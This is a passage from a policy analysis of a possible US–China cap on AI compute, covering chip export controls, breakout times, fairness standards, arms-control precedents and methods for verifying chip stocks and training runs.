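Washington could instead keep restricting chipmaking machines but let China buy chips up to its limit under the cap, provided the chips stay in monitored data centers. China's stock of chips would grow, but its factories would still add few after a breakout. The purchased chips would wear out within several years of the sales ending.

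The United States would have an extra advantage if the breakout required new chips. American companies would need only 2 million H100e a year to replace a fifth of 10 million, less than a tenth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. Chinese orders would help keep TSMC's production lines open, and in a breakout the US government could try to redirect those lines' output to American companies.

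The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a comparable bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. Suppliers have sold reactors and fuel but have been much more reluctant to sell plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Many developing countries complain that this breaks the promise, and Iran has long claimed a right to enrich. Washington could expect the same argument from China if it promised "peaceful compute" but withheld the machines.

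A buyer can also misuse what it receives. India made its first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the supply agreement did not provide for inspections. Chips are riskier in one respect, because a country could use an H200 for a forbidden model within days, while reactor fuel has to be processed before it can be used in a weapon.

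The monitoring technology is also limited. Nvidia has developed software that reports which country a chip is in, but Tang and Tran write that it seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which excludes the H200. Early versions can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which might show that it had left China but couldn't distinguish a declared data center in Shenzhen from a hidden one across the border in Hong Kong. After a breakout, China would keep all the chips it had bought, and Nvidia could not switch them off.

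Beijing might not want the chips on these terms. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Tang and Tran expect closer monitoring to strengthen China's preference for its own hardware. If the reported 70:30 ratio means 70 percent Chinese chips, domestic output of 1.1 million H100e would allow only about 470,000 H100e of foreign purchases a year. If a fifth of its chips failed each year, China's stock would level off just below 8 million H100e, and Beijing's own choice would have kept it under the limit. Rhodium Group also notes that a sliding scale rewards China for improving its chips, since each improvement gives the United States a reason to sell better ones. For both reasons, Beijing would probably value access to chipmaking machines more than access to chips.

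### Lifting controls in return for inspections

The two governments could tie each relaxation of export controls to something inspectors had checked. For example, if China let inspectors count the chips in its largest data centers, Washington might approve the export of 500,000 H100e. It could approve another shipment after inspectors counted the chips at smaller sites, and might allow access to chipmaking machines last, after several years of compliance. China's breakout time would fall a little with each step, and the United States could stop if inspectors found hidden chips.

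Under the Iran nuclear deal, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their nuclear sanctions only after inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. A procedure called snapback allowed a single party to bring back the UN sanctions even if Russia or China objected. The deal also set up a channel through which Iran could buy sensitive nuclear goods, with a committee of the other parties reviewing each purchase. A similar committee could approve sales of AI chips under a joint cap.

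Sanctions relief is easier to reverse than chip sales. Restoring sanctions stops future trade, though it can't recover money already paid. If the United States stopped selling chips, China would keep those it had already received and could use them immediately in a breakout. Sales of chipmaking machines are somewhat easier to reverse because the machines need foreign parts and service, but China could study and copy them. Negotiators could reduce the risk by keeping each shipment small compared with China's existing stock. By that standard, the H200s stored in Hong Kong would be a large first shipment.

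China would face the opposite risk, that the United States would carry out the inspections and then withdraw the benefits. Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. A president might also lack the power to keep his promises on chips. Tang reports that bills in the Senate would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China. Beijing would have reason to ask for a law protecting the sales, or to delay its most revealing inspections until it had received a large share of the chips.

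### Turning the controls on other countries

The MIRI draft would direct export controls at countries outside the agreement. The United States and China would stop keeping chips from each other and would jointly keep them from any country that had not accepted the limits. Otherwise, a third country could build a model that the agreement forbids, or host chips for the United States or China.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear technology. After India's nuclear test, they were among the seven countries that founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. China joined in 2004. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses also barred both countries from giving others the systems it limited. Meanwhile, CoCom's embargo continued, so joint controls on outsiders didn't require the two sides to trade freely with each other.

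The table assumes that US export controls would continue. If they were lifted, China could fill its limit with Nvidia chips and buy better chipmaking machines. Its factories could then add more chips during a breakout, so its training time might fall below ten months. If the two countries kept their existing restrictions on each other and only added joint ones, China's position would be close to the first row of the table.

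Joint controls would limit offshore compute in countries outside the agreement. If Malaysia stayed out, no new chips could legally go to Johor, and the clusters there would shrink as their chips failed. China would lose compute it rents, and the United States would lose planned sites in any Gulf state that refused to join. US chip companies would also lose some customers. Both countries would find it harder to hide chips abroad, provided that China enforced the rules on Huawei as strictly as the United States enforced them on Nvidia. Huawei has few chips to spare for export now, so restricting its exports would have little effect on China until chip production there grew.

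## What would each side accept, and what would it call fair?

Even if the two governments agreed on export controls, either might reject a cap as unfair or as a trap. Their officials have discussed AI risks but have so far not agreed to limit compute.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. In September 2026, they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House uses "super intelligence",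 Trump's preferred term for AI, while China uses "AI".

Neither announcement specifies which incidents the channel is for. In mid-November, the governments still had not said who would staff it or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, a government might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

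Describing the American agenda on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

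After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but did not define them. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in 2024, about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither promise limits how many chips a country can have.

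The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military pledge. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

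The dialogue planned for November may not have met as a separate session. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, a photo caption beside a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the meeting as set for November. Neither government appears to have published any results by December 5. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue.

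Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant who considers farm trade a much easier subject for them than AI or chip controls. A compute cap would be a harder subject than either of those.

### Why promises are hard to trust when power is shifting

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why countries fight when a deal would spare both the damage of war. Suppose country A would win a war with probability p, and the war would do damage equal to a share a of what they are fighting over to A, and a share b to B. Both countries would then do better than war with any peaceful split that gives A between p − a and p + b. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning and the damage to each side is 10 percent, A's share can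 be anywhere between 60 and 80 percent.

Fearon gives two main reasons why countries might fail to reach such a deal. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have a motive to misstate them. Or they may agree on the facts but not trust each other to keep the deal, which he calls a commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise.

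Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. In a simplified version of his model, two countries divide a prize worth 1 in each of two years. War gives the winner the whole prize for the remaining time but destroys a share d of it. The declining country has a chance p₁ of winning this year and p₂ next year. It fights now if

**2 × p₁ × (1 − d) > 1 + p₂ × (1 − d)**

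The left side is what the declining country expects from fighting now. The right side is the most it can get by waiting, which is the entire prize this year and then whatever it could win by fighting next year, since its stronger rival has no reason to offer more. If the declining country has a 90 percent chance of winning now and war would destroy a tenth of the prize, it fights when it expects its chance to fall below about 69 percent. If war would destroy half of the prize, it waits no matter how far its chance will fall.

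Refusing a compute cap, or breaking out of one while still ahead, is like choosing to fight, and the harm that an unrestrained AI race might do is like the destruction from fighting. A government that expects a race to end in disaster should therefore accept a larger loss of position than one that thinks AI is fairly safe. Trump's remarks suggest that he worries more about losing the lead than about disaster.

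The United States might give up an advantage it could not regain. Under a stock limit of 500,000 H100e, it would have to give up 13.9 million H100e, or a little over seven months of Nvidia's 2026 output. It could replace the chips if Taiwan's factories were still available. Its lead in models would be harder to restore, because Chinese companies would keep any methods they learned while American companies were making no progress.

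If China signed a limit on training runs, it might stay behind the United States and then lose a race to break the limit. The United States could keep its larger stock of chips, wait for a convenient moment, and probably finish a prohibited model 3 to 16 months before China. An American promise not to do this would do little to reassure Beijing, since a later president could withdraw from the agreement.

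It isn't clear which country is declining. The American lead in chips will probably grow for the next few years, but China's factories might catch up later. Each government could expect its position to improve and hold out for better terms, or expect it to worsen and fear any delay.

### Four standards of fairness

Xi wants relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Bessent wants "balance and reciprocity". Neither government has said what those terms would mean for compute.

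The table applies four possible standards to the estimated number of chips in each country, 14.4 million H100e in the United States and 1.8 million in China. The third row is for a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP with no new chips, assuming that American chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed and Chinese chips 20 percent.

| Standard | United States keeps | China keeps | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
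| Equal limits, at 1 million H100e | 1 million | 1 million | China |
| Equal percentage cuts, at 50 percent | 7.2 million | 900,000 | United States |
| Equal breakout times, with one year of training | 320,000 | 640,000 | China |
| A right to catch up first | 14.4 million | up to 14.4 million | China |

**Equal limits** are the easiest to explain, but how much each side gives up depends on the level. At 1 million H100e, the United States would give up 93 percent of its chips and China 44 percent. At any level above 1.8 million, China would give up nothing. Beijing could defend the rule as equal treatment of two great powers. American companies would point out that they had paid for nearly all the chips being scrapped.

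**Equal percentage cuts** spread the sacrifice in proportion to each country's stock. They preserve the American lead of eight to one, but they also lengthen the American head start in a breakout. If each country could train on its whole stock today, the United States would finish the run in 8 days and China in 130, a gap of four months. After both cut their stocks by 90 percent, the United States would need 81 days and China about 1,300, a gap of more than three years. China would therefore have reason to oppose deep cuts of this kind more strongly than shallow ones.

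**Equal breakout times** come closest to what the two militaries would care about. But China would get twice as many chips because its chips do less useful work, and it could ask for more if it also needed longer to mobilize. If it needed three extra months, its allowance would rise to about 850,000 H100e. Both countries would have a motive to look slow and disorganized during the negotiations and then prepare quietly afterward.

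A limit on chips alone couldn't meet even this standard. Starting with no chips, the United States could finish the run in a little over six months if it received a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output. The agreement would have to restrict factories too, including those in Taiwan.

**A right to catch up** could apply to chips or to models. To match the American chip stock, China would need another 12.6 million H100e. Nvidia could make that many in less than seven months, but China's own factories could never make up the gap at their present rate because old chips would fail too quickly. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up in models if American companies stopped. The United States would be giving China that year in return for only a promise to stop once it caught up.

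### The 5:3 ratio and Japan's withdrawal

Countries have accepted unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. The ratio roughly matched their existing fleets, so the treaty was closer to a freeze than to equal limits.

Japanese naval planners wanted 70 percent of the American total, which they considered the minimum for defending Japan. American codebreakers learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent, and the American negotiators held out for that. The Japanese navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had good reason to accept, because the United States could have built far more ships than Japan in an open race. Japan also got a ban on new American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for either fleet to fight near Japan.

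The treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan demanded equal limits, and when it didn't get them, it gave two years' notice in December 1934 and left at the end of 1936. The ratio was only part of the reason. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, and its military had gained power at home. But the unequal limits gave opponents of the treaty a simple grievance for as long as it was in force.

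China is in a similar position to Japan in 1921, because a freeze might leave it closer to the United States than an open race would. But the current ratio of American to Chinese compute, 8:1, is far more unequal than 5:3. If a 5:3 ratio let China keep all 1.8 million H100e now on its territory, the United States could keep 3 million and would have to give up 79 percent of its stock. The United States could make a smaller concession, comparable to the ban on fortifications, by limiting the size of its data centers. It could then keep more chips, but it would need longer to gather enough of them for a forbidden training run.

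### SALT I and the Senate

American politicians have also objected to having the smaller number. The 1972 SALT I agreement allowed the Soviet Union more land-based missile launchers than the United States, and up to 950 launchers on submarines compared with 710 for the United States. The Nixon administration could defend these numbers because the United States had more heavy bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile, and the agreement did not limit either.

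When Congress approved SALT I, it demanded, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, that any future treaty not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974, the two countries agreed in Vladivostok on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. SALT II, signed in 1979, also set equal ceilings, but opponents still called it a bad deal and the Senate never voted on it. Equal limits made a treaty easier to defend but didn't guarantee its approval.

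A compute cap would probably face the same test. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and a formula that gave China 640,000 H100e and the United States 320,000 would be very hard to defend there, even if engineers had calculated it carefully. Xi doesn't have to win a vote, but he would struggle to present an eight-to-one limit as fair and reciprocal.

A run limit avoids this problem because the same number of FLOP applies to both countries and neither has to scrap any chips. Their data centers would still have unequal computing capacity, which the treaty would not count. A run limit is therefore the easiest kind of cap to sign, but China would still know that the United States could break out first.

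### What could make an unequal deal acceptable?

One side could accept a worse position under the cap if it got something in return. Besides loosening chip controls, the United States could offer China access to American models. China would get much of the economic benefit of AI without training equivalent models itself. But Washington could end online access in a day, so Beijing would be relying on the kind of promise that Fearon distrusts. Handing over the weights would be a firmer commitment because the United States couldn't take them back, but China could then modify the models. Either offer would go against current American policy. Bessent says that American companies must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

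Trade benefits are more familiar to both governments, but those now under discussion are small. The two countries have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Under equal limits of 1 million H100e, the United States would give up chips and data centers that would cost about $430 billion to build at Colossus 2's price per H100e. China would give up chips and data centers that would cost about $63 billion at Horinger's price. These figures overstate the losses, because the buildings have other uses and older chips are worth less than new ones. Even so, American companies would probably have the larger claim to compensation, and China would be unlikely to agree to pay it.

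A phased start could reduce the commitment problem by making each shift in power smaller. For example, the United States could halve its stock three times, from 14.4 million H100e to 1.8 million, with inspectors confirming each cut. Both countries would then reduce their stocks together. The United States would have to go first, but it could stop after any step if China cheated. If each step took a year, though, China would make no cuts for three years, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

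The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let developing countries with low consumption of them delay their cuts by ten years. Richer countries later set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991, after the parties had agreed on the fund. The protocol is a good but imperfect precedent for a right to catch up. Extra Chinese refrigerators did not threaten American security, and industry soon had substitutes for the banned chemicals, while AI compute has no equally good substitute.

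The agreement could also have a fixed term, like the five years of SALT I. China would find less favorable limits easier to accept if they weren't permanent, and the United States would not have to trust China indefinitely. But both countries would have a reason to prepare for the limits to expire.

### The American case against a cap

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that a treaty would bind the United States far more tightly than China, because American courts would enforce it while the Communist Party could quietly tell Chinese companies to ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to punish, and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

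They also argue that a slowdown helps whichever country is behind. A run limit or a freeze on chip stocks might have the same effect. This is their strongest point, because it holds even if China never cheats. An American official who thinks the lead itself keeps the United States safe has little reason to accept either cap.

Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing when they claim that inspectors can't monitor compute, talent or electricity. (They say the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking machines and cloud access instead, but that also requires knowing where chips go, and they acknowledge that current enforcement has gaps. A treaty would at least allow inspectors into China, while export controls rely largely on what governments can learn from outside.

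Their alternative also has a time limit. They cite estimates that the American hold over key supplies will last five to ten years. If China then makes its own advanced chips, the United States will have less to offer in later negotiations. Someone who expects this might prefer to bargain now, while the United States can still ask for good terms.

### The Chinese case against a pause

The most detailed recent Chinese criticism concerns a proposal by Anthropic rather than a treaty. In June 2026, the company called for the option of a coordinated, verified slowdown among leading AI developers in several countries. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, questions both the plan and the company's motives. Three days before the proposal, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after investors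 had valued it at $965 billion. It released new models five days after the proposal.

A pause could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. This is a more serious objection than the suspicious timing, which doesn't make the proposal wrong. The Fudan researchers quote an American analyst who asks whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition in place or slow its rivals to gain room for itself. China could ask the same about an American proposal to freeze chip stocks at a ratio of eight to one.

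The researchers also think that AI changes too fast for arms control. Developers update their models every few weeks or months, so several generations could pass before negotiators finished a treaty. This is a good argument against rules written for particular models, but it has less force against a limit on the stock of chips, which last for years. They also argue that thousands of small developers could evade a pause, but this is a similarly weak objection to a cap on large training runs, which few organizations can afford.

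Their concern about military secrecy is harder to answer. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks. Anthropic's promises rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the researchers note that these leave many foreign military and intelligence uses unrestricted. If a cap exempted military computers, China could reasonably suspect that the United States would continue its most important work on them. If the cap covered them, both militaries would have to let foreign inspectors check some of their most secret sites.

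## What would each side need to verify?

How much inspection each country would demand depends on how early it must detect the other's breakout. If its only response is to break out too, the two countries' breakout times determine its deadline for detection.

### How early must each side notice?

Suppose a rival starts to break out today and needs Tr months to train the forbidden model. The other country notices after D months, breaks out at once and needs To months of its own. It finishes D + To − Tr months behind the rival. If it can tolerate a lag of m months, it must notice in time to satisfy

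**D ≤ Tr + m − To**

With breakout times of 1 and 12 months and a tolerable lag of 3 months, the faster country can wait 12 + 3 − 1 = 14 months after its rival starts before it has to respond. The slower country gets 1 + 3 − 12 = −8 months, so it would need warning eight months before its rival started. Inspectors can find chips and training runs, but they can't provide that warning if the rival hasn't yet decided to break out.

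The faster country probably shouldn't wait 14 months, because its rival would have had the model for the last two. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

Under a run limit, the earlier estimates for a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP were 4 to 5 months for the United States and 8 to 20 months for China. If each side could tolerate finishing three months after the other, the United States would have 6 to 19 months to notice a Chinese breakout. China would have to notice an American breakout on the day it began in the best case, and 13 months before it began in the worst case.

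Inspection alone can reassure the slower country only if the two countries' breakout times are close. If that country can tolerate a three-month lag and inspectors take two months to notice a violation, their breakout times can differ by at most one month.

The deadline can also get shorter during the agreement. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower needs 12 months to catch up in secret at the start, but only 8.6 months a year later. The leader has to detect the program and restart its own within that time, so monitoring that takes ten months to detect the program would be fast enough at the start but not after a year.

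### What could reassure the slower side?

One remedy is to give the faster country fewer usable chips. In the example above, if its breakout took 10 months instead of 1, the slower country would have a month to notice.

Making the chips harder to recombine into a large cluster would have the same effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. To break out, a country would first have to rewire its data centers, and inspectors could see the rewiring.

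The slower country could also prepare its own breakout. If it cut its time from 12 months to 4, it would no longer need advance warning, though it would have to notice the other country's breakout on the first day. These preparations would reassure the slower country's government but alarm the faster country's, because the faster country's deadline would shrink from 14 months to 6.

Inspectors would have a different deadline if the other side responded in some way other than breaking out itself. Cutting off a data center's electricity or attacking it only has to happen before the run finishes. If the run takes a month and the response takes a week, inspectors have about three weeks to detect it. An attack could start a war, however. Sanctions would work far too slowly to stop a one-month run, and could only make a government less willing to begin it.

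Detection can deter cheating without being certain. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and a detected one 1.0. Complying becomes the better choice once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or just under 2.5. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, and few defense ministries would find that reassuring. Gan also chose these values, and a government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance would be deterred only by a much higher chance of being caught.

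### What each side would look for

China would mostly want to watch a few very large American sites. SpaceX's Colossus 2 could complete the 4 × 10^27 FLOP run by itself in three and a half months, so occasional visits would be of little use. Chinese inspectors would want to be there permanently, with cameras and continuous readings of power use and network traffic.

Each side would also look for signs that the other was preparing to break out, such as a company moving customers off its chips or Congress debating the repeal of a ban on large training runs. Because an American project would probably leak, such signs might give China part of the early warning that inspections can't provide.

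The United States would have more time than China but a harder search. It would look for smuggled chips whose owners kept poor records, Huawei chips in half-empty provincial data centers, and hidden stocks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in a country where foreign journalists and researchers have limited access. Outsiders' estimates of China's chip stock are too uncertain to show whether a declaration is complete. American inspectors would also watch for chips being moved, since China might need 4 to 12 months to gather a million H100e.

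### Which methods are ready?

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns declared chips and where they are | Could start within a year | Undeclared chips |
| Site inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Usable now | Requires access to sensitive sites |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centers | Usable now | Small or disguised sites |
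| Factory monitoring | Where new chips go | Feasible now | Parts stockpiled earlier |
| Checks on chip use | Whether chips are training a model | Small pilots | Unproven against a hostile state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Usable now | Staff may be afraid to talk |

**Registers and inspections.** Under Scher and Thiergart's simplest scheme, countries declare their AI data centers, and inspectors check a random sample of the chips and install cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) would also have inspectors check a building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

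The difficulty is knowing whether the register is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. China's smuggled chips are a special problem because declaring them would give Washington evidence against the buyers and sellers, so an amnesty might be necessary.

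Chips could eventually report their own locations. Scher and Thiergart thought that secure versions were at least two years away, because a government with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and fake its location. They thought engineers could develop a tamper-proof add-on for existing chips in one to two years, then produce and install it in another year. China might not trust such hardware if it were American. According to Fudan University, the US rule that H200s pass through the United States for testing has already increased Chinese fears of tampering and back doors.

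Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). That figure rests on one study, in which a computer program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Sites above that size usually have cooling towers, which are rare on small commercial buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100e looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container.

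Huawei's chips would be easier to find than Nvidia's newest because they need more power for the same amount of compute. Including cooling, 10 megawatts would run about 3,400 H100e at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, compared with about 8,400 at the efficiency of Colossus 2. Smuggled Blackwells wouldn't need this extra power.

Whether 10,000 H100e is a good enough detection limit depends on the cap. At 40 percent of rated speed, a hidden cluster of that size would take about 32 years to do 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but only three days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

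A country could also hide a larger operation. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out disguised sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites and train a model across them. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers.

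Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the processors for advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant infeasible for now. In China, inspectors would focus on SMIC's advanced lines and CXMT's memory plants. They would also need purchase records and access to warehouses, since stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could supply a breakout without new production.

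**Checks on chip use.** To verify a run limit, inspectors need to know what declared chips are doing. They could compare power and network readings with the owner's records, or rerun part of a declared job to check that it gives the same result. The rerun would have to take place in a data center that both governments trust.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two early efforts. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system for rerunning jobs on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. Both projects are useful steps, but they are far smaller than a site with a million H100e, and neither appears to include Huawei's chips.

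In July 2026, AI company staff similarly warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately, and they asked the US government to help develop them (Fortune, 2026).

NIPP, an American think tank, rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability and that counting and capping suit only weapons (NIPP, 2026). This is a good objection to limits on what models can do, but it is weaker against a limit on the stock of chips, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count whatever their purpose.

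*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives whistleblowers the highest priority for finding secret projects. It cites as a model an American financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

That offer would be less useful in China, where leading AI staff and some of their relatives need permission to travel. Interviews could be held inside China, but Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee them to prevent misconduct, and few people would reveal a state secret in front of their own officials. This method would therefore help the United States less than it would help China, although the United States has more hidden activity to worry about.

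If the agreement also restricted research, people might be the only good source of evidence about compliance. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than 8 H100e. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

### When inspectors learn too much

The access that proves compliance can also help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, a government that secretly arms succeeds with probability λ in each period, and its success becomes obvious at once. If it fails, monitors detect the attempt with probability τ. The chance that it loses the benefits of the deal is therefore

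**λ + τ(1 − λ)**

If λ is 5 percent and τ is 20 percent, the chance of detecting cheating is 24 percent. More intrusive inspections that raised τ to 60 percent would raise that chance to 62 percent. But the inspected government would expect to do worse in a war or an arms race, because inspectors might find targets and weaknesses or recruit spies. If the access needed to deter cheating weakens a country too much, the two sides can't reach a deal, even if a cap would leave both better off.

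Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weakness, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could check them from outside. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

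Outsiders can see parts of an AI data center but not what happens inside. Daley explains that a monitor checking a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its compute, which sites do military work and how a company trains its models. A government might therefore restrict its data. The other side would then be less certain of compliance and demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis tools could make this worse by extracting secrets from records that seemed harmless when inspectors collected them.

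The two countries probably have different secrets to protect. Researchers already publish the locations and power use of the largest American data centers, so the United States would reveal little by declaring them. Rerunning jobs would be riskier for the United States, because it could expose training methods that American companies, unlike many Chinese ones, keep private. For China, a complete list of sites would be more dangerous, since Washington could use it to identify companies to punish for smuggling and buildings to attack in a war.

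The kind of cap affects whose secrets are at risk. A run limit would mainly expose American training methods because it requires checks on chip use, while a low stock limit would mainly expose locations in China because it requires a nationwide search for chips.

Some checks reveal less than others. Cameras can show that chips haven't moved without showing what they are computing, and a trusted device could report only whether a run stayed below the limit. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to confirm what such a system collected and kept, but he considers this unproven against a determined government. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement would leak some sensitive information.

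### Could unequal inspection be accepted?

Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical case in which inspectors mostly watch the United States. An American company, working with the government, builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will quickly design something far more capable and threatens war. To avoid war, Washington lets China verify that American AI development is moving slowly. China faces little monitoring in return because it has little compute. It might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

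They offer this as a plausible story rather than a forecast. It fits the detection condition in one respect, since the slower country needs the earlier warning. But light monitoring of China would be enough only if the forbidden model needed a lot of compute. Horinger could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in a week or two, so under a strict run limit the United States would need close monitoring as well.

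An American government would find it easier to accept a single rule for both countries that happened to affect American companies more. For example, the agreement could put permanent inspectors at every site above 100,000 H100e, which would cover many American sites and perhaps three in China. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly applied the same ban and inspection rules to both superpowers, but the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

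Such a rule would give China most of what it needs and the United States much less. In return, the United States could ask for the right to inspect undeclared sites at short notice. The two sides might then disagree over the number of visits. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

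Both governments might also resist surprise visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors demand entry to any site in a member country, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested such an inspection. The US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. China could cite that law if the United States demanded unlimited access to Chinese military sites.

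Some of this preparation could begin without a treaty. IFP recommends using the US–China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. Joint tests would show which methods work on both countries' chips, but they could take a long time. Daley gives the example of a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the 1996 nuclear test ban.

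### Could Chinese regulators enforce the rules?

Beijing could order companies to comply, but local officials might not report honestly. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials who want investment and prestige would have similar reasons to protect a data center or a local AI company.

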